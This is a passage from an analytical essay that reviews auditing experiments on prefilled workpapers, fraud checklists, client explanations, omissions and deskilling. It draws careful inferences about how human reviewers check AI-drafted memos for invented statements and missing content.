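Bonner and Majors wrote their instruction to address all three causes. Participants read that firm leadership wanted them to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct" and not to worry about the exact number. The firm's stated reasons were that the team is more likely to detect material misstatements if it raises a rating when the risk has risen, and more likely to finish in fewer hours than last year if it lowers a rating when the risk has fallen.

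An auditor who has read this can no longer assume that the firm accepts an old rating whenever the evidence is unclear. Keeping a wrong rating is now a mistake with stated consequences, so the auditor should regret it more readily. The auditor also no longer has to agonise over whether to give a 4 or a 5.

In the 2018 experiment, reminders to be careful did not reduce the harm from prefilling. One group read that auditors can't merely rely on earlier audits or on what they think they know about the industry, and that they should exercise professional scepticism, the questioning attitude that auditing standards require. Another group read a similar reminder with an example from the task. Neither reminder made any rating easier to change.

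With the new instruction, auditors using prepopulated workpapers got 9.26 of the changed risks right, up from 7.39. Their accuracy on unchanged risks barely moved, so they had not started changing ratings indiscriminately. The instruction improved accuracy on unchanged risks among auditors with blank workpapers, perhaps because they had been told that some risks would not have changed.

Bonner and Majors conclude that the instruction fully removed the harm from prefilling, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The remaining gap of 0.85 between the two formats is not statistically significant, but it is about a third of the original gap of 2.43. The key test, the interaction, checks whether the instruction narrowed the gap by more than chance would, and it was only marginally significant (p = 0.063 one-tailed, or about 0.13 two-tailed).

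The preliminary findings from USC Marshall raise a further doubt. The interaction was significant for risks that fell but not for risks that rose. The researchers attribute the non-significant result to a lack of statistical power, and they may be right. Still, the evidence is weakest for rising risks, where a firm would most want the instruction to work because an old rating can lead to a missed misstatement.

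### What the tests of the three causes supported

Bonner and Majors also asked participants about their attitudes, to see whether prefilling harmed some auditors more than others. For each attitude, they compared people one standard deviation above and below the average. One result fits implied endorsement. Without the instruction, prefilling reduced the number of correct ratings by an estimated 3.39 among auditors who felt strongly that it was acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure. Among auditors who felt this much less, the estimated reduction was 1.07, which is small enough to be due to chance.

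The effect of prefilling also depended on how committed the auditors were to accuracy. It reduced the number of correct ratings by 3.42 among those with weaker accuracy goals and by only 0.64 among those with stronger ones. Bonner and Majors take this as support for the effort explanation, since people who care less about accuracy should be more willing to save effort. The auditors harmed most by prefilling also benefited most from the instruction.

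Worries about regret did not predict anything, but the questions also failed to distinguish the two fears they were meant to measure, wrongly changing a rating and wrongly keeping it. Auditors who worried about missing a misstatement did so whether it would come from changing a rating or keeping one, and the same was true of worries about going over budget. The regret explanation therefore remains untested rather than disproved. The evidence for implied endorsement is also fairly weak. Its one-tailed p-value was 0.088, and participants described their attitudes after the task, when someone who had just kept a dozen old ratings might well decide that keeping them was acceptable.

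### Results the auditor is glad to see

Auditors can also accept a wrong answer because they like it. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (Glover, Prawitt and Wilks, 2004) studied a test in which an auditor estimates a figure and compares the estimate with the client's. An official panel reported in 2000 that such tests were too weak in about 20% of the cases where auditors used them as their main evidence.

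In the first of two experiments, audit seniors checked a bank's interest income by multiplying its average loan balance by its average interest rate. This test was weak because they had figures only for the start and end of the year, with all types of loan combined. If loans stood at $100 million on both dates but at $140 million for most of the year, the auditor's estimate of income would be far too low.

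For 36 of the 65 seniors who gave usable answers, the expected income differed from the bank's figure by $792,300, well above the $525,000 materiality threshold. For the other 29, the difference was $146,200, which suggested that nothing was wrong. The researchers produced the two results by swapping some of the quarterly figures, so both versions used the same weak method.

The seniors who got the reassuring result rated the strength of the weak test's evidence at 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, and those who got the alarming result rated it at 2.9. Everyone then ran a better test, using quarterly figures for each type of loan, and it pointed to a material misstatement. When the two groups rated the weak test again, their scores were almost the same, 2.7 and 2.8. The seniors evidently knew what made a test weak, but those who got a reassuring result did not use that knowledge until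 running the better test reminded them of it.

Glover and colleagues added another group to check whether the drop was a reaction to the surprise of finding a misstatement. Both tests found nothing wrong for this group, yet ratings of the weak test still fell, from 3.7 to 3.1. They also asked 68 auditors which outcome they would prefer, and 56 chose no significant difference, mostly because it meant less work.

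There is some reason to rate a test higher when it agrees with the client's figure. Most clients' figures are roughly right, so a test that agrees with them is more likely to be accurate than one that doesn't. But the auditor runs the test to find out whether this client's figure is right, so judging the test by that figure makes the check circular.

In the second experiment, 84 audit seniors and 90 graduate students all received the reassuring result. Before calculating anything, half of each group had to list at least one weakness in the version of the test that last year's team had performed. Seniors who did this rated the evidence at 3.3, compared with 4.1 for seniors who did not. The corresponding ratings for students were 2.8 and 2.9, no real difference.

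Glover and colleagues argue that the exercise works by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, and that the students had too little of it. The exercise had room to lower the students' ratings even though they started low, because their average fell from 2.87 to 1.82 after they saw the better test. If the same holds for AI drafts, reviewers who know a subject would benefit from listing a draft's likely weaknesses before reading its conclusion, while reviewers new to the subject would have little to list.

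### True explanations that don't explain enough

When a figure looks odd, auditors usually ask the client why. Suppose sales exceed the auditor's expectation by $1.2 million, and the sales director explains that the company won a large new customer. The customer and the contract are real, but the contract brought in only $400,000, which leaves two-thirds of the discrepancy unexplained. An auditor who confirms that the contract is genuine but doesn't check how much it brought in will miss this gap.

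Anderson and Koonce examined this problem in a 1995 article on using explanation to evaluate the causes that clients suggest. To explain a discrepancy properly, an auditor has to set out how the suggested cause would have produced all of it. In the example, the auditor would have to ask for the amount of the contract as well as proof that it exists.

In the dissertation *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) found that auditors who wrote down why a plausible, innocent cause might be correct came to believe in it more, while writing down why it might be wrong made them believe in it less. A reviewer who has to summarise a model's reasoning may therefore become more convinced by it, unless the summary must also include the case against it.

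Auditors are also more lenient toward explanations from a machine than from a client. In *The Effect of Client vs. Decision Aid as a Source of Explanations* (Anderson, Moreno and Mueller, 2003), auditors evaluated explanations that could not account for an unusual fluctuation. They rated the same explanation as more sufficient when it came from a decision aid than when it came from the client. The researchers had suspected that auditors might see an aid as highly objective.

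Whether professionals trust an AI system more or less than a person seems to depend partly on who the person is. In the experiment on the bank's loans, some auditors gave less weight to evidence from AI than to the same evidence from their firm's own valuation specialists, who have no motive to explain a problem away. The result here looks like the reverse, but the human source was a client, who does have that motive.

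*The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk* (Ballou, 1996) studied the risk that reviewers accept a client's innocent explanation for an unexpected fluctuation when a misstatement has in fact occurred. Financial services specialists from two international firms reviewed a completed workpaper on one such fluctuation. Some had to write review notes, the usual list of deficiencies for the preparer to fix. Some received short guidance on how to evaluate tests of such fluctuations, designed to help them organise what they knew. Others had both the notes and the guidance, or neither.

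The guidance reduced the risk of wrongly accepting the explanation, and writing notes increased it. When reviewers had the guidance and also wrote notes, the effects offset each other. Reviewers must check that a workpaper is legible, consistent and complete, and Ballou suggests that recording these points leaves them less attention for asking whether the conclusion is false. Correcting a model's wording and layout could distract reviewers in the same way, and their many edits would make the review look thorough.

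### Knowing that an aid doesn't fit, and using it anyway

People sometimes follow an aid even when they know about its flaw. In a tax experiment reported in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997) compared people working with and without a structured aid. They asked whether users would rely on the aid despite knowing that it left out relevant features of the task, and found that users applied it to a case it did not fit. Their explanation is that relatively inexperienced people follow an aid's steps mechanically, without engaging in the judgment the steps are meant to support.

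If that is right, a general warning won't help much. A notice under a chatbot's answer that it may contain mistakes is accurate, but the reader still has to remember it when reading the particular sentence that is wrong. A checklist with missing items poses a related problem, except that the user may not know anything is missing.

The timing of an aid's recommendation affects what evidence people look for afterwards. Roberts (2002), in *The Effects of Decision Aid Recommendations on Users' Cognitive Processes*, had students make judgments from financial data with help from an aid. Students who saw the recommendation at the start then looked mainly for information that supported it, while those who saw it later looked mainly for information against it. The recommendation also distorted students' memories of the data to match it.

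The early recommendation influenced the students' judgments less as they received more information. But a professional who opens a finished draft before reading the source documents is in the less favourable condition, because they see the answer before the evidence. Reading the documents first would avoid this, but it would take up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

### Which fabricated statements should get through?

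These experiments involved stale ratings, weak tests and incomplete explanations, so any conclusion about fabricated content is an inference from them. Suppose a language model drafts a memo on whether a client's largest customer will pay an overdue bill. The auditor expects the customer to pay and would like to close the file.

An auditor is likely to accept the draft's invented statement that the customer's payment terms are the same as last year's, because it matches what the auditor expects, accepting it takes no action, and checking it means finding the current contract. The auditor is also likely to accept an invented record of a recent part-payment, because it supports the conclusion the auditor wants. The same applies to a claim that the customer is withholding the money over a damaged shipment, if a shipment really was damaged but accounted for only a third of the bill. The auditor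 can confirm the damage and never compare the amounts.

An auditor should be much less likely to accept an invented claim that the customer has filed for bankruptcy. The claim would force the client to record a loss and create more work for the auditor, so the auditor has a strong reason to check it. The auditor should also catch a statement that contradicts something they know well, such as the customer's line of business, because that error, unlike most of the others, takes almost no effort to detect.

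If this is correct, review will not remove errors evenly. Suppose a draft contains ten false statements, five that make the customer look reliable and five that make it look unreliable. A reviewer who catches one of the first five and four of the others has halved the number of errors. But the draft's errors were balanced, and four of the five that remain support the more comfortable conclusion, that the customer is reliable. The reviewed memo may therefore be more misleading than the draft.

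The 47% error rate for changed risks in prepopulated workpapers is not a forecast of how often reviewers would miss such statements. The auditors were near the start of their careers, and those given blank workpapers still got 30% wrong, so much of the difficulty lay in the task itself. Trials with language-model drafts are a better guide to the rate.

The effort a check takes should also affect which inventions reviewers catch. A search can settle whether a cited court case exists, whereas deciding whether a risk has moved from 3 to 4 takes judgment, and two careful auditors may disagree. Reviewers should therefore catch many more invented citations when they can open each source with a click than when they have to request a file from the client, even if the citations are equally welcome. An invented figure attributed to a real 200-page document is harder to catch, because the document opens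 and looks right, and the reviewer still has to find the page.

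## Do aids make reviewers miss what is not there?

Omissions are hard to find partly because nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to look for them. The search also has no clear end. A reviewer checking a memo's 40 factual statements knows when the last one is done, but nobody can count the facts the memo leaves out. Most of those facts don't belong in the memo, so the absence of a fact doesn't by itself indicate an error. The reviewer has to compare the draft with an independent idea of what it should contain.

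A reviewer's idea of what should be there can come from the source documents, a standard list or memory. Relying on memory takes the least effort but doesn't work very well. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) report in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* that people facing important personal decisions often fail to think of up to half of the objectives on their own that they later recognise as important. A reviewer may likewise overlook a missing clause but agree at once that it mattered once someone points it out, which makes the omission look easy to spot in hindsight.

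A checklist helps reviewers notice what is missing because they only have to recognise the items on it. But they may stop looking when the list ends, or mistake completing the list for making a judgment.

### Fraud checklists that made auditors less suspicious

Auditors call the warning signs of fraud "red flags". A US auditing standard listed 25 of them, and its successor listed 42 (Moyes, 2007, *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness*). Firms turn such lists into questionnaires, on which the auditor marks each sign as present or absent before rating the risk of fraud.

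In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, Pincus (1989) had senior auditors assess a case with or without the questionnaire. The study used one case with fraud and one without. Auditors who used the questionnaire considered a fuller and more uniform set of possible warning signs than those who didn't. The questionnaire made no significant difference to ratings in the case without fraud, but in the fraud case its users judged worse, rating the risk of fraud lower than non-users did.

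Pincus could only guess at the reason, and Wood describes two of the guesses in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. Questionnaire users may have considered fewer of the facts that mattered in this case, or they may have weighed good, neutral and bad signs evenly while non-users concentrated on the bad ones.

To illustrate the second guess, suppose a questionnaire has 40 questions and the client shows six serious warning signs. The auditor answers "no" 34 times, so the finished form looks mostly reassuring, even though the absence of a bankruptcy threat doesn't make a chief executive who dominates the board any less of a risk. An auditor without the form might notice only four of the six signs and still be more worried, because they thought about little else.

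*The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (Asare and Wright, 2004) examined the work that auditors plan after rating the risk. The researchers gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that had led to enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and others had none. Some also had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests, while others planned their tests from scratch. The researchers compared each plan with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and asked the auditors how willing they were to consult fraud specialists.

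Auditors with the risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective tests than those without it, and they were no more willing to consult a specialist, who might have supplied what their plans lacked. Auditors who rated the risk higher wanted a specialist's help more but did not plan better tests, so being suspicious evidently wasn't enough for them to work out which tests were missing.

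Everyone in this experiment worked on a fraud case, so the lower ratings alone could mean that the checklist lowers every rating, whether or not there is fraud. Pincus's experiment makes that less likely, because the questionnaire had no significant effect in its case without fraud. This uncertainty doesn't affect the result for the standard programme, because the benchmark measured the plans themselves.

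An auditor who has some idea of how a client's managers might cheat knows what to look for. A dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, reports that auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when prompted to link a client's red flags to its managers' goals. Those who identified more relevant risks also planned more relevant tests. A high risk rating alone doesn't indicate how managers might cheat, which may be why it didn't improve auditors' plans in Asare and Wright's experiment.

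Wood proposes that checklists may also lower suspicion by increasing the influence of irrelevant details. In an experiment with 140 audit seniors, some read a case about a textbook publisher that included irrelevant details, such as the company dropping one of its 11 holidays. These details lowered fraud ratings by an average of 0.63 on a 0-to-9 scale among auditors with a checklist and raised them by 0.15 among those without one (p = 0.040, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because much of the gap comes from auditors without a checklist in the high-risk version of the case. The irrelevant details raised their ratings by 0.53, an increase that Wood's theory doesn't predict.

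### Missing what the aid does not list

Seow (2011) tested whether people overlook items because an aid leaves them out, in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*. The fraud experiments found poorer judgments and plans but didn't show this directly. Seow's task concerned internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second person to approve refunds.

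In Sarmiento's *Exploring The Impact Of Technology On Accounting* (2014), 94 students in an accounting information systems class read a description of a company's sales process. They had to identify the controls it contained and suggest controls that were missing. Suggesting missing controls resembles a reviewer's search for omitted content, because the students had to think of controls that the description didn't mention.

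Seow randomly assigned the students to a restrictive aid, a flexible aid or no aid. A restrictive aid forces the user through fixed steps or a fixed list. According to Sutton and colleagues, students with the restrictive aid had to say whether each control on a set list was present or absent, while students with the flexible aid saw a similar list but wrote their own lists of strengths and weaknesses. Students with the restrictive aid were worse at identifying items that the aid did not prompt.

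The two lists were similar, so a poor list can't easily explain the difference. More likely, students who answered every question felt they had finished the job. Students who wrote their own lists had to decide when to stop, and the blank line below their last entry probably prompted them to look for another.

The participants were students, so the result may be weaker among people who know the subject well. But Sutton and colleagues point out that restrictive systems are increasingly common in professional work and that novices prefer them. They also cite a study in which physicians gave up their own answer because the system hadn't proposed it. In 5.2% of all cases, physicians gave up a correct answer this way.

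Structure can narrow a group's thinking too. Audit teams must discuss how a client's managers might commit fraud. The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices* (2023), in which five academics summarise 40 studies, advises teams to share ideas freely before sorting them, because too much structure early on may inhibit new ideas. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which covers research on fraud risk from 2017 to 2023, also reports that structured brainstorming technology can reduce performance.

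### What checklists do well

None of this means that reviewers should work from memory. In *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*, Jean-Lin Seow (2009) gave a case with six real warning signs of fraud to 107 company directors and others close to the role, and to 119 accounting students. This is not the researcher who tested restrictive aids. Some participants also received a checklist that covered three of the six signs and three that the case did not contain. The instructions warned that the list was not exhaustive.

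Directors and students both identified only about three of the six signs on average. The checklist raised the number by about 0.6 for a student with average technical knowledge. It helped students with less knowledge the most and made no significant difference to those with more. It did not help directors find more signs. The researcher counted listed and unlisted signs together, so the students' gain may have come entirely from the three on the list.

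Wood's experiment provides similar evidence for checklists, although the article doesn't emphasise it. In the high-risk version, the chief executive's family filled four of the seven board seats, and much of management's pay depended on aggressive sales targets. The checklist included questions about control by a small group and overly aggressive sales goals. Among auditors who read only relevant facts, those with the checklist rated the risk of fraud at 7.00 and those without it at 6.07. Based on the published figures, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pincus found the reverse, so fraud checklists do not always reduce suspicion, and they may increase it when they name the signs that matter in the case.

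How a list is organised also matters. *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise* reports two experiments, with 115 and 78 accounting students, on aids organised the way experts organise their knowledge of fraud. Students who used these aids assessed complex fraud risks more like experts than did students whose aids were not organised this way.

A checklist can thus help with listed items and hurt with unlisted ones, and its net effect depends on how much it covers. Suppose a case contains ten risks and a reviewer without a checklist finds 60% of them. With a checklist, the reviewer finds 90% of the listed risks but only 30% of the others. If the list covers seven of the ten, the reviewer finds 7.2 on average, against 6 without it. If the list covers three, the reviewer finds only 4.8. The two ways of working tie when the list covers five. In general, the checklist raises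 the number found when it covers more than this share of the risks:

(rate without a checklist − rate for unlisted items) / (rate for listed items − rate for unlisted items)

The percentages are invented, but the formula shows why the 2011 result on restrictive aids matters. A short checklist does harm only if it makes people search less for the items it leaves out. If they searched for those items as much as before, the numerator would be zero and even a short list would help.

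The formula also treats all risks as equally serious, and they usually aren't. A generic list covers risks that are common among clients, so the ones it misses tend to be specific to one client. Managers who know the auditor's list can also choose a fraud that isn't on it. *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance* (Murthy and Wheeler, 2017) reports that the PCAOB recommends that auditors consider questionnaires customised for each client instead of generic ones.

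### Omissions look innocent

An auditor who finds an omission may still not take it seriously. Hamilton (2020), in *Error or Fraud?*, reports experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. Managers chose to leave a transaction out of the financial statements rather than record it wrongly, and to leave critical information out of supporting documents rather than include misleading information. Auditors were less sceptical of both kinds of omission than of the corresponding false entries, and generally believed the omissions were unintentional.

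The auditors' leniency is understandable, since people often forget to record things but rarely invent a sale by accident. But it gives dishonest managers a reason to prefer omission, so an omission is more likely to be fraudulent than it seems. An auditor who assumes a missing expense is an oversight will probably correct it and move on, while one who suspects fraud will look for more.

Reviewers may react similarly to AI drafts. An invented citation is alarming and gives the reviewer a reason to distrust the rest of the memo. A missing clause could have been left out to save space, so the reviewer may add it without wondering what else is missing. This is an inference, because the experiments concerned managers' intentions, and a reviewer may not think of a language model as having intentions.

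Comparing a summary with its source also can't reveal what a dishonest client left out of the source. If managers leave a side agreement out of a contract file, a model can summarise the file accurately and completely, and a reviewer who reads every page will find nothing wrong with the summary. To notice the gap, the reviewer needs information from outside the file. The *Journal of Accountancy* article similarly recommends that auditors base their expectations of account balances on industry data, cash flows and measures such as units sold, because managers can manipulate these less easily than the client's other financial figures.

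### Which omissions should get through?

No experiment described above used a language model's summary, so what follows is an inference from older aids. Like a restrictive aid, a summary presents a fixed set of topics, and a reviewer who works through them one at a time will feel at the end that they have covered the subject. Unlike a wrong answer in a prefilled form, a topic missing from the summary isn't on the page for the reviewer to see.

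Reviewers should usually catch an omission when the output itself shows that something is missing, as when a table gives figures for only three of the year's four quarters or a summary refers to "both guarantors" but names only one. They should also do fairly well at noticing missing standard items. Anyone who works with leases expects a summary to give the rent, the term and the renewal options, and will probably notice if one is missing.

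Reviewers should do worst at noticing missing material that is important because it is unusual. Suppose a lease lets the landlord end it if the tenant's largest customer leaves. Few reviewers would have that clause on their mental list of things to check, and a summary that omits it can still read as complete. A reviewer who knows the tenant's business may ask how the tenant could lose its premises, much as an auditor might ask how a particular management could cheat. A reviewer who doesn't ask that question has to read the lease to find the clause.

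Asking for a complete summary could make the problem worse if the model responds by adding headings for more standard topics. The summary would look more thorough but may still omit the unusual clause. By analogy with the restrictive aid, the extra headings could also make the reviewer less likely to search beyond them.

### Can the same model write the checklist?

A reviewer short of time might ask the model that wrote a memo to list what such a memo should contain, then check the memo against the list. This check can catch an omission only if the list includes the missing item.

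Suppose a memo should contain 100 facts and the draft omits ten. A checklist that covers 90 of the 100, with gaps unrelated to the draft's, will include nine of the missing ten on average. A checklist from the model that wrote the draft may also cover 90 but include none of the missing ten, because the model overlooked the same facts both times. The two checklists would look equally good to anyone who measured only their coverage.

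At the invented detection rates above, a reviewer would find six of the ten omissions without a checklist, 8.4 with the independent checklist, and three with the checklist that shares the draft's gaps. In the last case, the reviewer would also have a completed form with every item matching the memo, and a supervisor would probably take that as evidence of a careful check.

In the worst case, the model's checklist omits everything its memo omits. How much the gaps overlap should depend on why the model left something out and on how the reviewer asks for the checklist. If the model dropped a lease clause to keep the memo short, a separate request for a checklist might well recover it. If it misread the clause or failed to treat it as important, the checklist will probably omit it too. A checklist derived from the finished memo can hardly contain what the memo lacks. One that the model writes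 from the task alone, before it sees any draft, has a better chance of including the standard items, but it will still miss an unusual clause that appears only in the lease.

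## Do experts review better than novices, and does using an aid wear skill away?

A reviewer who has to notice that an unusual clause is missing gets no help from the draft and often none from a checklist, so catching the omission depends largely on what the reviewer already knows. Firms therefore have a reason to have experienced people check AI work. But professionals have traditionally gained experience by doing the work that firms now hand to AI. Arnold and Sutton's 1998 theory of technology dominance covers both problems.

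### The theory's predictions

In the theory, reliance depends on four conditions: the user's experience with the task, the task's complexity, the user's familiarity with the aid, and cognitive fit, or how closely the aid's approach to the problem matches an expert's. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) explain in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* that only task experience matters for novices, because they have no other feasible way to reach an answer. Experienced users need the other three conditions before an aid is worth their effort.

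Arnold and Sutton saw the greatest danger where the aid's expertise far exceeds its user's. Suppose an aid recommends whether an insolvent retailer should close or keep trading. A trainee may classify the retailer's debts wrongly when entering them, then know too little to see that the resulting recommendation makes no sense. A partner who has handled fifty insolvencies is less likely to make the mistake and more likely to notice its effect. When the user's expertise matches the aid's, Arnold and Sutton expected reliance to improve decisions, with person and system working like two colleagues who exchange views. If they are right, the people most inclined to rely on an aid also run the greatest risk by doing so.

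The theory also predicts that long-term use of an aid deskills its users, meaning that they lose skills or never develop them. It further predicts that a profession that uses such aids widely for a long time will add less to its own knowledge.

In their 2022 extension, Sutton and colleagues kept these predictions and added explanations. They propose that novices put their effort into operating the system instead of thinking about the decision, and come to mistake what they can look up for what they know. They also propose that if a system lets experts choose when to take part in a decision, they will take part less and less, until they are out of practice and as vulnerable as novices.

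The extension also replaces cognitive fit with "cognitive congruence", the match between the aid's reasoning and what the user believes an expert would do. Most tests of the theory used experienced people who weren't experts, and such people can be wrong about the best approach. A user may therefore trust an aid because it makes the same mistake the user would have made.

Much of the reasoning about novices comes from research on internet search, which Sutton and colleagues assume carries over to professional systems. Their additions are hypotheses to test, although some of the older predictions already have supporting evidence.

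### Tests of the four conditions

Hampton's 2005 experiment is the only one that tested all four conditions together, according to Sutton and colleagues. It supported three of them but could not analyse the fourth, familiarity with the aid, because every participant reported high familiarity. Williams (2020), in *The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, notes that Hampton's questions measured how comfortable people were with the interface. Someone can be comfortable with the interface without knowing how often the aid is right.

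Knowing an aid's track record may matter more. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people repeatedly forecast whether share prices would rise or fall. They could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, and they quickly adopted it once they saw that it outperformed them.

Williams studied over 4,900 real transactions at an organisation that used a decision aid. Users relied on the aid less when its algorithm was more complex. Sutton and colleagues count this study as strong support for the whole model, and suggest that an algorithm's complexity could be used to measure the task's complexity. On that reading, the result counts against the theory, which predicts that people rely more on an aid when the task is more complex. Williams treated the two kinds of complexity as separate and had expected reliance to fall as the algorithm became more complex.

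### Do novices make worse decisions with an aid?

Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments*, compared novices with experts (partners, directors and managers) on an insolvency problem. The aid made the novices' judgments more biased and the experts' less biased. The novices overreacted to new evidence, while the experts used the aid's advice to temper a bias they normally had. These opposite effects are the clearest support for the theory's claim about mismatched users. In a later experiment with an improved version of the aid, experts relied on it more when it explained what it was doing and why.

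Some tax software warns users that an item on their return might attract an audit by the tax authority. The item may be legal, and a user who knows that can leave it alone. Masselli, Ricketts and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of Embedded Intelligent Agents on Tax-Reporting Decisions*, compared people who got such warnings with people who didn't (120 people in total, according to Williams). Novices who saw the warnings reported significantly higher taxable income than novices who didn't, while knowledgeable taxpayers reported about the same income either way.

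The novices mistakenly treated a warning as proof of an error. A junior reviewer could do the same with an AI draft, deleting a sound but unusual statement because a checking tool had flagged it. The knowledgeable taxpayers were less swayed by the warnings, which was a strength if their returns were right, but people who ignore unjustified warnings may ignore justified ones too.

Novices can still do better with software than without it. Noga and Arnold (2002) found that tax software made both inexperienced and experienced preparers more accurate, although the inexperienced ones often still did worse. Hageman (2010), in *The Role of Confidence in Tax Return Preparation*, adapted their task for 114 students, 75 from a first undergraduate tax course and 39 from a graduate one. Each student prepared a return for a fictitious family, either on paper or with TurboTax.

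Before they started, the graduate-course students were more confident than the undergraduates about preparing a return by hand. The two groups were about equally confident about preparing one with software, so the undergraduates apparently expected the program to make up for what they didn't know. The program did prevent many errors. At least one error was made by 79% of the students working on paper, compared with 41% of those using TurboTax.

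Hageman also asked students how many errors they thought they had made, and compared their answers with the actual number. Software made no significant difference to overconfidence across all students, but among the 46 paper users and 23 software users who had made errors, the software users were significantly more overconfident. They were also more likely to have left out dependants, wages or deductions, probably because one wrong answer to the program's questions could affect several parts of the return.

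This comparison excludes everyone the software saved from error, so the 23 may have been weaker students than the 46, and TurboTax may not have made anyone overconfident. The pattern matters more to a supervisor than its cause. Fewer returns prepared with software will be wrong, but the people who submit the wrong ones will be more confident that they are right. A supervisor who decides what to check by asking juniors how confident they are will therefore miss a larger share of the wrong returns prepared with software than of those prepared without it.

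Novices may also notice that an aid is biased and still be unable to correct for it. *Decision-aids for non-expert decision makers* (2020) tested aids whose suggestions were biased but as informative as unbiased ones. If an aid's estimates are always 10% too high, for example, a user can simply scale them down. The non-experts agreed with the biased aid less, which suggests that they had noticed the bias, but they didn't adjust for it in their own performance.

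### When professionals ignore the aid

An experiment on lie detection fits the theory less well. In *Technology Dominance in Complex Decision Making* (Jensen, Lowry and colleagues, 2010), students and law enforcement professionals judged recorded interviews in which some people were lying about serious matters. Both groups became more accurate with a decision aid, but both tended to ignore it when it contradicted their own judgment. The professionals relied on it less than the students did, and often didn't look at the explanations for its conflicting assessments.

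Arnold and Sutton would have predicted the difference in reliance between the groups. But they expected novices to defer to an aid with more expertise than they have, and to risk worse decisions as a result. These students resisted the aid's advice when it conflicted with their own judgment, and still improved.

The professionals' behaviour is a reason for caution about relying on expert reviewers. An aid is most useful when its answer differs from the user's, because the difference can reveal a mistake. An expert who dismisses the aid's answer without reading the reasons for it can't tell which answer is wrong. The insolvency experts did respond to explanations, so experience doesn't always lead people to ignore them.

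A lack of feedback might partly explain why experience doesn't always bring skill. Police officers often never find out whether someone was lying, so years of interviews could build their confidence faster than their accuracy. Auditors have a similar problem with some estimates, because a client's loans may take years to go bad, and by then other people may be auditing the client. A long career is better evidence of reviewing skill in work where people regularly learn that they were wrong.

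### Does skill fade, or fail to form?

Deskilling can mean that a skilled person gets worse from lack of practice, or that a newcomer never becomes skilled. There is more evidence about newcomers, but much of it compares different people at a single point in time instead of following the same people over time.

In the best-known comparison of auditors, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) had audit seniors from several firms identify a client's risk factors without their firms' software. Sutton and colleagues report that seniors from firms with highly restrictive systems did significantly worse than those from firms whose systems left them more freedom.

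This is what we would expect if restrictive systems stop auditors from learning. But the seniors were not randomly assigned to their firms, and a firm that chooses a restrictive system may also recruit different people, train them differently or have simpler clients. The seniors from restrictive firms may also have found it stranger to work without software, which would lower their scores even if they knew as much. Because the researchers tested everyone only once, the result can't show that anyone lost a skill.

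In another 2008 experiment, McCall and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause. One group of people learning management accounting used a computer system that made information easy to find, while another group searched printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects during the course. But when both groups took a test without any materials several weeks later, the group with the system remembered significantly less and performed worse, so the quality of the projects was a poor guide to how much each method had taught.

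That experiment lasted weeks, whereas professional expertise takes years to develop, and its participants used a reference system that didn't write anything for them. Noga and Arnold's tax study had a similar result, according to Sutton and colleagues' 2018 article, which cites it as evidence that people learn less when they use automated tax systems. The software therefore seems to have improved the returns but reduced what users learned from preparing them.

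The main evidence that experienced people lose skill over time is a 2018 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. A company's finance department installed a system that took over tax planning from its staff. A few years later, the company discontinued the system and gave the work back to the same people, who could no longer do it competently. Sutton and colleagues put the staff's remaining knowledge at the level of advanced novices.

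This case involved the same people before and after, unlike a comparison between firms. But it covers only one organisation, with no similar department that kept doing the work by hand. Tax rules and the company's own affairs can change in a few years, so some of the difficulty may have come from new material the staff had never learned.

Interview studies differ on whether junior auditors recognize their own limits. In Dowling and Leech's 2014 study of a large firm, new auditors thought the firm's system made them better than their predecessors, while experienced colleagues doubted that the newcomers could manage without it. In Stensjö's 2020 study, junior auditors admitted that they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. Senior people in many professions complain about their juniors, so the experienced auditors' doubts are weak evidence by themselves.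 The juniors' admissions are more persuasive because they had no obvious reason to make themselves look worse.

The prediction that a whole profession will stagnate remains largely untested. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to tell when a field's knowledge has stopped growing. They cite a study in which marketers, given a system meant to help them innovate, simply accepted the ideas it identified. That shows how stagnation might begin, but the 2022 extension allows that a profession can also learn from building better systems.

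### How audit firms say they handle it

Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), interviewed 14 people, mostly from the Big Four, about these risks. Seven were audit partners, four were auditors or managers, two were technology specialists and one worked for a professional organisation. They described AI that did narrow tasks, such as doing a first pass at testing a large volume of expense documents and then forwarding them to an auditor for review. One firm's platform had more than 10,000 users in 14 countries.

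The interviewees said their firms limited deskilling by keeping AI use optional, choosing narrow tasks and training staff in the technology. But use wasn't entirely optional, because managers who didn't use a tool had to explain why. Like Grant Thornton's memo rule for sample sizes, this requirement makes one choice more work than the other.

One partner said that if a firm gives AI only small, routine jobs, the AI won't have enough experience to be sceptical, but if the firm gives it work that requires a lot of judgment, "then auditors would lose experience." The same partner wasn't worried about juniors losing the skills for repetitive work, since those skills might become obsolete and juniors were learning many technical skills anyway. But learning to operate an AI tool doesn't teach someone what a suspicious invoice looks like. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite earlier research that found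 auditors need experience with low-value tasks to use AI well on higher-value ones.

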